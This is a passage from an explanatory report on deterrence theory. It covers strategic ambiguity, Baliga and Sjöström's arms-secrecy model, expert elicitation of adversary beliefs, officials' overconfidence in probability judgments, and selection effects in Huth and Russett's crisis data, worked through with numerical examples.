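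An optimistic challenger reacts the other way. A clear statement that convinced it *p* was 0.3 would have deterred it, but given a range from 0.05 to 0.4, it can act on the lowest figure and attack. A defender with a strong threat therefore has more to lose from vagueness than one with a weak threat. Challengers that badly want the prize may also be the most inclined to interpret a vague threat optimistically.

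A challenger may also ask why the defender is being vague. If resolute defenders always spoke plainly, vagueness would be a sign of softness, as failing to mobilize was in the signaling game. Vagueness can deter only if some resolute defenders also have reasons to be vague. They may want to avoid making an ally reckless or suggesting that any attack short of a stated line will go unpunished. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) gives another reason. A state may face one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike first if the state were growing strong, so a clear statement either way could bring an attack.

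People often defend vague threats with an argument that also applies when the challenger knows the probability of punishment. Ben-Haim quotes the Israeli strategist Yehoshafat Harkabi, who wrote of massive nuclear retaliation that "it is not certainty, but rather doubt, that deters." But a known 1 percent risk can also deter, as in brinkmanship, so Harkabi's remark supports threats of unlikely but terrible punishment, not necessarily vague threats.

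In Ben-Haim's analysis, more uncertainty about the consequences of attacking makes an attack less appealing, while more uncertainty about the consequences of waiting makes it more appealing. A defender should therefore be vague only about what it will do if attacked, and be as clear as it can that it will not strike first. President Reagan's plan for missile defenses gave Soviet leaders a reason to doubt that waiting was safe, because the defenses could have protected either American missiles for use in retaliation or American cities after an American first strike.

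### Ambiguity about weapons

The best-known formal model of strategic ambiguity concerns what weapons a state has. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the challenger is a big power and the defender is a small power that may have tried to build advanced weapons. The defender can admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the challenger then decides whether to attack.

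Some challengers always attack and some never do. Others are opportunists, who attack a defender they know to be unarmed but not one they know to be armed. If the defender always reveals what it has, being unarmed invites attack, so it tries to arm. If it never reveals what it has, the possibility that it is armed deters opportunists even when it is unarmed, so it has less need to build weapons.

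A simplified example with an opportunistic challenger shows the trade-off. Attacking is worth 10 to the challenger if the defender is unarmed and −40 if it is armed. Leaving an armed defender alone is worth −25 to the challenger, because the weapons might reach terrorists. The defender loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 5 if it is attacked while armed. Trying to arm lowers the defender's payoff by 0.8 and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

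| | Full disclosure | Full secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders that try to arm | All | Half |
| Defenders that are armed | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of attack | 20%, always on the unarmed | 20%, on armed and unarmed alike |
| Defender's expected loss | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Challenger's expected loss | 18 | 10 |

Both sides do better with secrecy in this example, even though the challenger mistakenly attacks an armed defender 8 percent of the time. That result depends on the numbers chosen. Baliga and Sjöström find that when weapons are costly enough, the defender would not build them even under full disclosure, so a challenger has no reason to tolerate secrecy. When weapons are cheap, the defender probably builds them anyway, and opportunistic challengers prefer inspections. Secrecy helps every kind of challenger only when the cost of weapons is between these extremes. If mistaken attacks are common,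 secrecy can also hurt the defender while helping the challenger.

In the model, an armed defender cannot end the danger by showing its weapons. A few defenders are "crazy" types that might share weapons with terrorists, and they gain more than normal defenders from keeping their weapons in peacetime. The challenger would therefore assume that a defender that unexpectedly revealed weapons was crazy, and attack it. As in the signaling games, secrecy lasts because of a belief about a move that nobody makes, but this belief passes the Intuitive Criterion.

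Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s. He told his inner circle this but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought that would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, by Meirowitz and Sartori, shows more generally that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their strength even though this creates a risk of war.

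In the example, the challenger does not know whether a particular defender is armed, but it puts the probability at exactly 0.4 and maximizes expected utility, so none of this is ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. The model therefore shows that hiding information can deter an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, but it is not evidence about whether people fear unknown odds more than known ones.

### Experiments on uncertain punishment

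The closest evidence comes from research on crime and cheating. In 1991 Jeff Casey and John Scholz published experiments in which people made hypothetical decisions about whether to cheat on their taxes. Describing the chance of getting caught vaguely made people more honest when the chance was low and less honest when it was high. One likely reason is that a chance of about 5 percent has much more room to be higher than lower, while the opposite is true of a chance of about 95 percent.

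In 2012 Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness published a laboratory experiment in which participants could earn more by "speeding" but risked a fine. Participants sped less often when they did not know which enforcement regime was in force. Their uncertainty was milder than Ellsberg's ambiguity, because they knew the possible regimes.

If states behaved like the taxpayers, vagueness would strengthen threats that a challenger doubts, such as a threat to start a nuclear war for an ally. It would weaken threats that the challenger thinks a defender will almost certainly carry out, such as a promise to defend its own territory. This fits the calculations above, in which vagueness helped a defender with a weak threat and could hurt one with a strong threat.

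But this evidence applies only loosely to states. The participants risked small or imaginary sums and decided alone, whereas a leader has advisers, who may narrow the range of probabilities or widen it by disagreeing. An honest taxpayer also knows that he will not be fined, but a state that holds back may still fear an attack, as Israel did in 1967. The same dislike of unknown odds can then push a state toward war, and experiments that offer a safe alternative cannot measure how strongly.

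## How do analysts estimate what an adversary believes?

A defender applying these models to a real adversary needs numbers for the adversary's beliefs and values, even if its leaders have never quantified them. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has developed tools for this. As Wright (2025) describes them, analysts assess how the adversary sees the costs and benefits of taking a specific action and of holding back. Analysts can rarely question the adversary's leaders, so they often ask an expert to answer in the leaders' place. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting these answers in the form of probabilities and values.

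### One expert in the challenger's place

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published an unusually complete example in *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest, 2018). In its scenario, an unnamed challenger considers seizing land from the defender's ally. Both states have tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military targets in a regional war. The defender has larger forces overall but needs weeks to bring them to the ally.

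The model is a *decision tree*, a diagram that branches wherever the challenger makes a choice or something happens that it does not control.

1. The challenger mobilizes or leaves things as they are.
2. The defender mobilizes fully, partially or not at all.
3. The challenger attacks or holds back.
4. An attack either stalls or overruns the defender's forces.
5. If the attack stalls, the challenger sends more troops, uses a nuclear weapon or gives up. If it succeeds, the defender has the same three options.

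The war can continue for a few more steps, until one side gives up or the challenger risks escalation by firing a second nuclear weapon. Software solves the tree from the end backward, as in the earlier games, but only the challenger makes decisions. The defender's moves are chance events whose probabilities represent the challenger's beliefs.

Those beliefs came from an interview with Jacek Durkalec, an expert on extended deterrence at the laboratory. He judged that a challenger thinking of mobilizing would expect full mobilization in response with probability 0.1, partial mobilization with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.3. If the defender mobilized fully, the challenger would expect an attack to overrun the defender's forces with probability 0.3. It would then expect the defender to use a nuclear weapon with probability 0.01, to send more troops with probability 0.6 and to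 concede with probability 0.39.

The tree therefore has no single value of *p*. A challenger that attacks a fully mobilized defender expects a quick victory with probability 0.3 × 0.39, or about 12 percent, and an immediate nuclear response with probability 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3 percent. So *p* is 0.88 if punishment means anything that denies the challenger a quick victory, but 0.003 if it means an immediate nuclear response. Later in the war, the challenger thinks a nuclear response is more likely.

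### Turning trade-offs into weights

The tree also needs a value for every possible ending. Edmunds and colleagues scored each ending by the challenger's losses on four scales that run from 0 to 1. The scale for military casualties reaches 1 at 100,000. Two others measure lost credibility at home and abroad. The fourth is 1 if the challenger risks nuclear escalation by firing a second nuclear weapon and 0 if it does not.

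To add up the losses, they needed to know how much each one matters to the challenger. They showed Durkalec pairs of hypothetical outcomes and adjusted one outcome in each pair until he thought the challenger would find both equally bad. He judged, for example, that the challenger would find a loss of 0.5 in domestic credibility with no casualties as bad as 12,500 casualties (0.125 on the casualty scale) with no loss of credibility. If the weights on the two scales are *w*₁ and *w*₂, then 0.5*w*₁ = 0.125*w*₂, so domestic credibility has a quarter of the weight of casualties. Two more comparisons gave the other ratios, which determine all four weights because the weights must sum to 1.

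| Loss to the challenger | Casualties as bad as the full loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Military casualties | 100,000 | 0.571 |
| Risk of nuclear escalation | 30,000 | 0.171 |
| Credibility at home | 25,000 | 0.143 |
| Credibility abroad | 20,000 | 0.114 |

The challenger begins with a domestic credibility loss of 0.3 because its economy is stagnant and its people are restless. Under these weights, doing nothing is as bad for it as losing 7,500 soldiers. If Durkalec had said 25,000 casualties instead of 12,500 in the first comparison, the weight on domestic credibility would have been 0.25, and doing nothing would have been as bad as losing 15,000 soldiers.

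The figure for nuclear escalation combines the probability of war with how bad that war would be. A risk as bad as 30,000 casualties could be a 1 percent chance of a war as bad as 3 million casualties, or a 10 percent chance of one as bad as 300,000. A defender trying to make escalation look worse would want to know which the challenger had in mind.

### Varying the weights

Edmunds and colleagues regard the weights as the most speculative numbers in the model, so they did not rely on Durkalec's answers for their main results. Instead, they varied the weights three at a time across their whole range and solved the tree to find what the challenger would do in each case. Each combination of three weights is a point in a cube, and the share of the cube in which a choice is best indicates how widely that choice would appeal to challengers with different priorities.

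In the model, a challenger whose attack has stalled may use a nuclear weapon if it gives no weight to the risk of escalation. At a weight of 0.25, the challenger never does. Nuclear use occurs over a wider range of weights if the attack succeeds at first and the defender then stops it by sending more troops, so a defender that shows its resolve late in a war may make nuclear use more tempting. Even then, nuclear use is the best choice in only about 0.2 percent of the cube.

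Edmunds and colleagues then changed the defender's policy or weapons and measured the cube again at this late stage of the war.

| Change to the defender | Change in the share of the cube where the challenger gives up |
|---|---|
| Promises not to use nuclear weapons first | Falls by about 8% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | Falls by about 12% |
| Has only submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Rises by about 9% |
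| Has no air-launched cruise missiles or bombs | None |

In the first two cases, the challenger more often sends additional troops instead of giving up, but it does not use nuclear weapons more often. Before the first attack, the promise makes no significant difference.

The 8 percent would be a change in the probability that deterrence works only if every combination of weights in the cube were equally likely, including those of challengers that care about almost nothing except their reputation abroad. The result also assumes that the challenger believes the promise, because Edmunds and colleagues modeled it by setting the probability the challenger assigns to nuclear first use to zero. A challenger that dismissed the promise would keep its old estimate and behave exactly as before.

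Their method therefore protects the conclusions better against mistakes about what the challenger values than against mistakes about what it believes. The software can vary any of the model's 80 variables, including all of Durkalec's probabilities. The published comparisons vary the weights, but they change the probabilities only to represent new policies.

### Networks of causes

A tree's branches multiply with each round of fighting, which is one reason Edmunds and colleagues allowed each side only one reinforcement and one use of a nuclear weapon. A causal network avoids this growth by listing the influences on a decision instead of every sequence of events. In 2021, Strategic Command asked how it should model the risk that deterrence fails. Robert Elder, a retired Air Force general at George Mason University, proposed a causal network in *Modeling Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure*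 (Elder, 2021).

Elder splits the risk into the probability that the adversary sees a need to act and the probability that it expects an advantage even after the United States responds. The need to act depends on what the adversary would gain or lose by restraint and whether it feels threatened. The expected advantage depends on whether the action would succeed and whether the adversary could bear or block the American response. Punishment is only one of several influences. Elder also suggests leaving the adversary a less harmful way to meet its need, for instance when its leaders face pressure at home to act.

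He gives no numbers, and his two probabilities alone do not determine the risk of attack. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the adversary sees a need to act and a 50 percent chance that it expects an advantage, and that it attacks exactly when both are true. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent. But leaders who feel they must act may talk themselves into believing they can win. The risk would be 40 percent if they always did so, and zero if the two never occurred together.

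Elder's "advantage" must also mean an advantage over waiting, or the model will miss desperate challengers, such as the one in the province example that expected to lose 15 by doing nothing.

A related report from George Mason University (2021) explains how a *timed influence net* combines such causes. Each point in the network is a statement that is true or false, such as "the adversary believes the United States will respond." Arrows connect causes to effects. For each arrow, analysts supply two numbers for how the cause influences the effect, one for when the cause is true and one for when it is false. They also specify how long the influence takes.

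The net combines the influences using a variant of a rule called *noisy-OR*. In the basic rule, each cause present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs unless they all fail. If a need to act would by itself lead to an attack with probability 0.5, and an expected advantage would by itself do so with probability 0.3, then together they lead to an attack with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

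Five causes can be true or false in 32 combinations, and an expert would otherwise have to give a probability for each combination. The basic rule needs only five numbers because it assumes that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others. It cannot represent a need that leads to war only when the adversary also expects an advantage. Multiplying the two probabilities does represent that case.

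In a net, causes with no arrows leading into them are normally independent of each other. If sending bombers makes an adversary both more certain of punishment and more afraid of a first strike, the analyst must draw an arrow from the bombers to each belief, or the two beliefs will be unrelated in the net. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a net cannot directly show the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side's fear increases the other's.

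The George Mason report advises planners to interpret the resulting probability as a relative change in effectiveness, not as a specific value. This is sensible, but the net may still rank two plans in the wrong order if an arrow is missing.

### Putting a distribution on the adversary's beliefs

Durkalec's answers give each of the challenger's beliefs a single value, as if the expert knew it. In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis*, a method that includes the analyst's doubt about those beliefs. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes it as an answer to weaknesses in game theory and ordinary risk analysis. The analyst models the adversary's decision, gives a range of values to everything unknown in it, and calculates how often the adversary would attack.

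Suppose the defender knows that the province is worth 10 to the challenger. It thinks the challenger's *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.45, and *C* is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 90. A defender that used only the middle values, *p* = 0.25 and *C* = 40, would calculate a critical risk of 0.2 and expect peace.

| Perceived cost *C* | Critical risk | Chance that *p* is below it |
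|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 13% |

Averaging the last column gives a 40 percent chance of attack. The defender can then test a policy, such as a military exercise. If the exercise would shift the range for *p* to between 0.15 and 0.55, the chance of attack would fall to about 19 percent. If the defender would lose 10 in an attack, the exercise would reduce its expected loss by a little over 2. In more complicated models, a computer draws thousands of sets of values at random and counts how many lead to an attack.

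The analyst may also be unsure how the adversary makes decisions. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, suggest assigning a probability to each decision method the adversary might use. If *C* is 40, a challenger that maximizes expected utility has a 38 percent chance of attacking. A challenger that weighs outcomes like Tversky and Kahneman's median student, and treats the status quo as neutral, never attacks, because its critical risk of 0.046 is below every value in the range for *p*. A defender that finds the two methods equally plausible would estimate a 19 percent chance of attack.

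This method resembles Harsanyi's games, except that the defender is unsure of the challenger's type, rather than the challenger being unsure of the defender's. The range of values describes the possible types of challenger. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods give the same answer if the defender moves first and the challenger sees its move. However, adversarial risk analysis does not require both sides to agree on the probabilities of the types, and it gives analysts a procedure for constructing those probabilities.

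If both sides move at once, the defender must also estimate what the challenger expects the defender to do, which may depend on what the challenger thinks the defender believes. Banks and colleagues recommend ending this chain of estimates when the information runs out and treating whatever remains as completely uncertain. They acknowledge that every version of the method takes considerable effort. The ranges also depend on expert judgment, so they can include only the doubts the expert already has.

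### Does breaking the question into parts help?

An analyst could instead ask an expert directly how likely the adversary is to attack. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 96 people in Spain. In April 2019, the researchers asked them whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition.

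Participants first gave a direct forecast for each event. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the person's actual chance of success. The lowest acceptable chance of success is 1 minus the critical risk, so it would be 0.8 for the challenger in the province example. Nearly 64 percent of participants contradicted themselves at least once, for instance by predicting that someone would probably act even though they had estimated the chance of success to be below that person's minimum.

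Gomez and colleagues scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A rule that predicted action with certainty whenever the chance of success exceeded the minimum did worse than the direct forecasts, but three milder rules did better. One divides the chance of success by the sum of that chance and the minimum, so a chance of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.6 give a forecast of 54 percent.

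Even so, about half of the recombined forecasts scored worse than 0.25. Some of the improvement may also have come from the milder rules pulling forecasts toward 50 percent, rather than from participants thinking about the other person's decision. One of these rules can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 percent. The average of the recombined forecasts from participants who were consistent on all three questions scored better, at 0.194. The experiment covered three events and had no expert participants, so it provides modest support for breaking the question into parts.

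### Several simple adversaries

Paul Davis, of the American research organization RAND, has spent decades modeling particular leaders, including Soviet leaders, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il. His *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (2016) says that best estimates of how adversaries think have often been wrong, so it recommends building more than one model of an adversary and choosing a strategy that does not depend on the best estimate. Some of his models were complex computer programs, but RAND's *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* argues that models should be extremely simple when they inform high-level decisions.

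In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) used prospect theory in an early model of how opponents behave. They assumed that opponents become unreasonably willing to take risks as they grow more dissatisfied with their situation and where it is heading.

The prospect-theory versions of the province example illustrate the approach. A challenger content with the status quo had a critical risk of 0.05, one that still regarded the province as its own had 0.18, and one that also expected to lose a further 15 by waiting had 0.64. A threat that leaves *p* at 0.3 deters the first two but not the last. If the defender can also remove the further loss, perhaps by lifting sanctions, the last challenger's critical risk falls to 0.18 and the same threat deters all three, so the defender does not need to know which one it faces.

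An analyst who gave the desperate challenger a probability of 5 percent and then averaged might never have looked for this remedy. But an analyst still has to think of the desperate challenger before modeling one. Davis calls building such models a mixture of art and science, and warns analysts against assuming that an adversary reasons as they do.

### Seven analysts and a cyber attack

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. An *influence diagram* is a network like George Mason's that also contains decisions and payoffs. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and economic pressure. In the model, a defender fears a cyber attack on its power grids and ports and can choose one of five countermeasures or none.

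Vonk and colleagues took initial estimates from the literature, and seven junior analysts adjusted them once after seeing them as charts. The estimates were ranges for each measure's cost, the damage an attack would still do, and the chance that the adversary would attack anyway. For offensive cyber operations, the range for that chance was almost flat from 0 to 1, reflecting almost complete uncertainty. A computer then drew 1,000 sets of values from the ranges and ranked the measures for each set.

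For five of the six options, the chance that the adversary would attack influenced the result more than any other input. Public threats and offensive cyber operations were sometimes among the best measures and sometimes among the worst, because they do little to limit the damage if the adversary attacks anyway. Analysts would therefore gain the most from better estimates of the adversary's reaction, which is also the hardest thing to observe.

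The ranking itself is less convincing. Market restrictions, such as banning an adversary's technology suppliers, ranked first most often. But according to the paper's appendix, they cost $400 million on average, while sharing intelligence with allies costs $150 million. Even if an attack were certain, a defender that shared intelligence would suffer about $200 million of damage on average, for a total loss of about $350 million. That is less than the cost of the restrictions alone, so the stated inputs do not seem to produce the reported ranking.

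In a second version, the adversary chooses whether to attack, and the defender knows the adversary's payoffs. The defender picked intelligence sharing in 712 of the 1,000 runs, and the adversary attacked in 19. A defender that knows exactly what its adversary wants can nearly always find a measure that deters it. The low number of attacks is therefore largely a result of assuming that the defender already knows what elicitation is supposed to find out.

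### How well do officials judge probabilities?

All these methods need people who can turn what they know into sensible probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) tested this ability in 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending courses at four military colleges. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

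| Officials' estimate | How often the statements were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they were far too confident. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have improved their scores by making every estimate less certain. They were even more overconfident when forecasting events than when judging current facts.

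Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions with two such versions, the average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. An analyst may therefore give too high a figure whether asked how likely it is that an adversary doubts American resolve or how likely it is that the adversary believes in it.

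Two minutes of reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than always answering 50 percent.

The survey measured quick judgments, and careful analysis may do better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were not confident enough. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates and found that the early ones were very overconfident but that later ones were better. Correcting every expert's figures by Friedman's table would therefore be a mistake.

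The table does show how much can depend on calibration. In an earlier example, a defender was 90 percent sure that the challenger's *p* was 0.3, which would deter an attack, and saw a 10 percent chance that it was 0.1, which would not. If judgments held with 90 percent confidence are right only 57 percent of the time, the risk of attack is 43 percent instead of 10.

### What a stand-in can establish

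Friedman could score the officials because his questions had answers he could check. Nobody can score Durkalec's probability of 0.1 for full mobilization, because it describes the beliefs of an unnamed government in an imaginary war. Even if the war happened, the defender's response would not show how likely the challenger had considered it.

A specialist in Western deterrence policy may also know better than the challenger what the defender would do, and has to set that knowledge aside when asked what the challenger expects. Otherwise, the model will give the challenger accurate beliefs about the defender and miss the failures Jervis described, in which the challenger's beliefs were wrong.

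Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate and can matter most. Durkalec's estimate of a 0.01 chance of nuclear use after a successful attack meant a 0.3 percent chance overall, while an estimate of 0.05 would have meant 1.5 percent. The challenger in the brinkmanship example had a critical risk of about 1 percent, so it would attack at the lower overall risk and hold back at the higher one. An expert who is sure that nuclear use is very unlikely has little basis for choosing between 0.01 and 0.05, and testing the expert's calibration at that level would take hundreds of comparable judgments.

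Even a single expert can provide a complete and explicit set of assumptions. A colleague who thinks the challenger would expect full mobilization with probability 0.4 can substitute that number and check whether the conclusion changes. This is much harder to do with a written assessment that calls the adversary "likely to underestimate our resolve." If the challenger in the model makes the same choice for every value that informed people find plausible, it matters little whose values the analyst chose.

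Asking several experts separately would help find that range. If they disagree, the spread of their answers suggests how uncertain a careful analyst should be. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since the experts have probably read the same studies and learned about the adversary from the same few sources.

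## Can beliefs be recovered from the record of past crises?

Nobody asked the leaders in most past crises how likely they thought punishment was, so researchers have tried to infer their beliefs from what they did. From one attack, researchers can infer only that *p* was below a critical risk, which they may not know. They might learn more from many crises, such as how much an alliance or a larger army usually raised *p*.

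Archives are full of orders, speeches and reports of troop movements, but they seldom record what a leader expected the other side to do. When deterrence succeeds, there is often no event to study. If a government decides not to attack a neighbor because it expects the neighbor's allies to fight, historians may find no record of that decision.

Political scientists separate *general deterrence*, which keeps a rival from making a threat, from *immediate deterrence*, which tries to stop a rival that has already made one. *Deterrence theory* points out that a state needs immediate deterrence only after general deterrence has failed. Most statistical studies are about immediate deterrence, because it produces crises that researchers can count.

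Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled the best-known collection of past crises, which covers 58 between 1885 and 1983. In each, a challenger threatened a third country and a defender answered with a threat of its own. By their count, deterrence succeeded in 34 and failed in 24.

### Why strong commitments can look useless

Huth expected a defender's threats to work better when the defender had a visible stake, such as an alliance, in the country it was protecting. In his 1988 analysis, however, none of his measures of either side's interests had a reliable effect. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, argues that challengers had already taken these interests into account before making a threat. An alliance is usually public, so the states it deters make no threat and do not appear in the data.

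Suppose 100 states each want to seize a province. Eighty are opportunists with the usual critical risk of 0.2, and 20 are determined states with a critical risk of 0.8. Backing down in public is embarrassing, so a state makes a threat only if it would attack at its initial *p*. If the province's owner has no alliance with the defender, *p* starts at 0.1 and all 100 states make threats. The defender then mobilizes, which raises *p* to 0.27, as in the earlier signaling example. The opportunists back down and the determined states attack, so the defender's threat works 80 percent of the time.

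If the owner does have an alliance with the defender, *p* might start at 0.5, and only the 20 determined states make threats. Mobilization raises *p* to 0.77, which is still below 0.8, so they all attack. An analyst who looked only at crises would find that threats to defend allies never worked, although the alliance had kept 80 states from making threats. This distortion is a *selection effect*, which arises because the observed crises are those in which some threats had already failed to deter.

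Fearon tested the idea on Huth and Russett's data. If a visible tie makes the defender more likely to fight, it should also make the defender's threats in a crisis less likely to succeed, so the two correlations below should have opposite signs.

| Defender's tie to the protected country | Correlation with the defender fighting if deterrence fails (24 cases) | Correlation with deterrence succeeding (58 cases) |
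|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographic closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The signs are opposite for every tie except trade. The correlations are weak, though, and with 58 cases any correlation smaller than about 0.26 in either direction could easily be due to chance. When Fearon controlled for other influences, the negative effect of alliances on success was more than twice its standard error, but the effect of closeness was not.

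The same reasoning changes how to interpret military strength. After 1945, threats by defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and threats by defenders without them in 2 of 9. Fearon doubts that fear of nuclear war explains the difference, because he sees at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger. He thinks challengers avoided the vital interests of nuclear powers and probed their distant ones, where they were unsure whether the defender would respond and were ready to retreat if it did. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others.

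Selection can also make a doubtful warning more effective than a convincing one. In July 1914 Austrian leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, so its mobilization was believable but changed nothing. German leaders thought British intervention much less likely. When a British warning reached Berlin on the night of July 29, the German chancellor cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, although German leaders still thought Britain might stay out. Fearon (2002, *Selection Effects and Deterrence*) considers this evidence supportive but not decisive, partly because nobody knows what an earlier British warning would have achieved.

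### Which crises count?

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of Huth and Russett's cases, accepted only ten as genuine attempts at immediate deterrence, and counted at most two of those as successes. Both pairs of researchers used a definition that requires a challenger to be considering an attack and a defender to have committed itself to resist, but they disagreed about what counts as evidence that these conditions were met.

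Huth and Russett judged intentions from behavior, such as troop deployments and official statements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents and other historical evidence that each side was serious. For instance, they excluded Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait because it was probably a bluff. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions independently of how each crisis ended.

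Lebow and Stein concluded that immediate deterrence rarely works, and that leaders determined to mount a challenge are prone to biases that make them ignore warnings. Fearon shows that rational leaders could produce the same low success rate. In the example above, an analyst who kept only the states that seriously intended to attack would drop the 80 opportunists and find that threats never worked. The analyst therefore can't tell from the low success rate whether challengers were biased or just determined.

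Judging whether deterrence succeeded also requires guessing what the challenger would have done without the threat. Lebow and Stein often excluded cases because they found no sign of a planned attack. Fearon replies that a challenger has no reason to plan a costly attack while it still hopes to get what it wants by bargaining. The defender's threat may have kept the challenger from winning concessions instead of preventing a war.

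Whether deterrence succeeded in the Munich crisis of 1938 depends on the definition of success. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia and held back partly because Britain and France might fight, but they also let him take the Sudetenland. Huth and Russett originally coded the case as a failure, and Lebow and Stein coded it as a partial success. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, a 2001 article by Vesna Danilovic, adds compromise as an outcome between the two. This category describes such cases better, but it does not show which concessions the threat prevented.

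### Adding the cases in which nothing happened

Researchers can reduce selection effects by including states that were not in a crisis. *Deterrence theory* describes a test by Stephen Quackenbush that starts from pairs of states that could have fought each other. He estimated their preferences from their relative power and the similarity of their alliances, and found that the record generally supported the predictions of Zagare and Kilgour's theory. But peace between two states may mean that neither wanted to attack, and similar alliances are a rough guide to what a government wants.

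In *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army, Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) relied on historical judgment instead of a game-theoretic model. They drew 16 possible influences on deterrence from earlier research, then used five of the main criteria to code 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country. They also studied four cases in depth: Cold War Scandinavia, West Berlin, Kuwait in 1990 and Georgia in 2008.

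Mazarr and colleagues found that the most important influence on whether deterrence succeeded was how strongly the aggressor wanted to act. Desperation over security or status seemed to be a more common motive than opportunism. The second most important influence was how clear the United States had been about what it would not accept and how it would respond. They found no failure of deterrence in which the United States had been entirely clear.

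In the basic condition, motivation determines the critical risk and clarity affects *p*. The RAND study's finding about motives need not conflict with Fearon's opportunistic probes, because the study was about large-scale attacks, which opportunists usually avoid. Its finding about clarity is harder to interpret, because the United States tends to speak most clearly where it has the most at stake and has stationed troops. Clear words may have deterred attacks, or the stakes and troops may have. A historian who knows that a state attacked may also be more likely to judge it highly motivated.

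### Fitting a game to the outcomes

In strategic estimation, an analyst looks for the payoffs that would make a game produce the outcomes in the record, instead of guessing each leader's beliefs. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) applies this method to the one-sided game, which has only two moves.

1. The analyst writes each side's payoffs as a weighted sum of things that researchers can measure, such as troop numbers. The weights are unknown.
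2. To each payoff the analyst adds a random amount. In some versions of the method this represents errors in choosing, and in Signorino and Tarar's it represents private information. Either way, an observer can predict choices only as probabilities.
3. The analyst calculates the probability that the defender would fight and uses it as the challenger's *p*.
4. Given *p*, the analyst calculates the probability that the challenger attacks.
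5. A computer searches for the weights that make the outcomes of the actual crises most likely.

Let *d* be how much better off the defender looks to an observer if it fights than if it concedes, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the random amounts. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, then

*p* = Φ(*d* / (*σ*√2)),

and the probability of an attack is

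Φ([(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*] / (*σ*√(1 + *p*² + (1 − *p*)²))).

The expression in square brackets is the value of an attack from the basic condition. The table uses the province example, with *B* = 10, *C* = 40 and *σ* = 10.

| Defender's advantage from fighting, *d* | Challenger's *p* | Chance of attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.002 | 76% | 0.2% |
| −20 | 0.08 | 67% | 5% |
| −10 | 0.24 | 44% | 11% |
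| 0 | 0.50 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1% | 1% |

A more resolute defender always makes an attack less likely, but war is most likely at the intermediate levels of resolve in the middle of the table. At the top the defender gives way, and at the bottom the challenger holds back. Standard statistical methods usually assume that each factor only raises or only lowers the chance of war, so they would miss this rise and fall.

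An analyst with real data infers *p* from the outcomes. If 44 of 100 similar crises led to an attack and the defender fought in 11 of those, the third row fits best, so the analyst concludes that the challengers put *p* at about 0.24.

### What the 58 crises show

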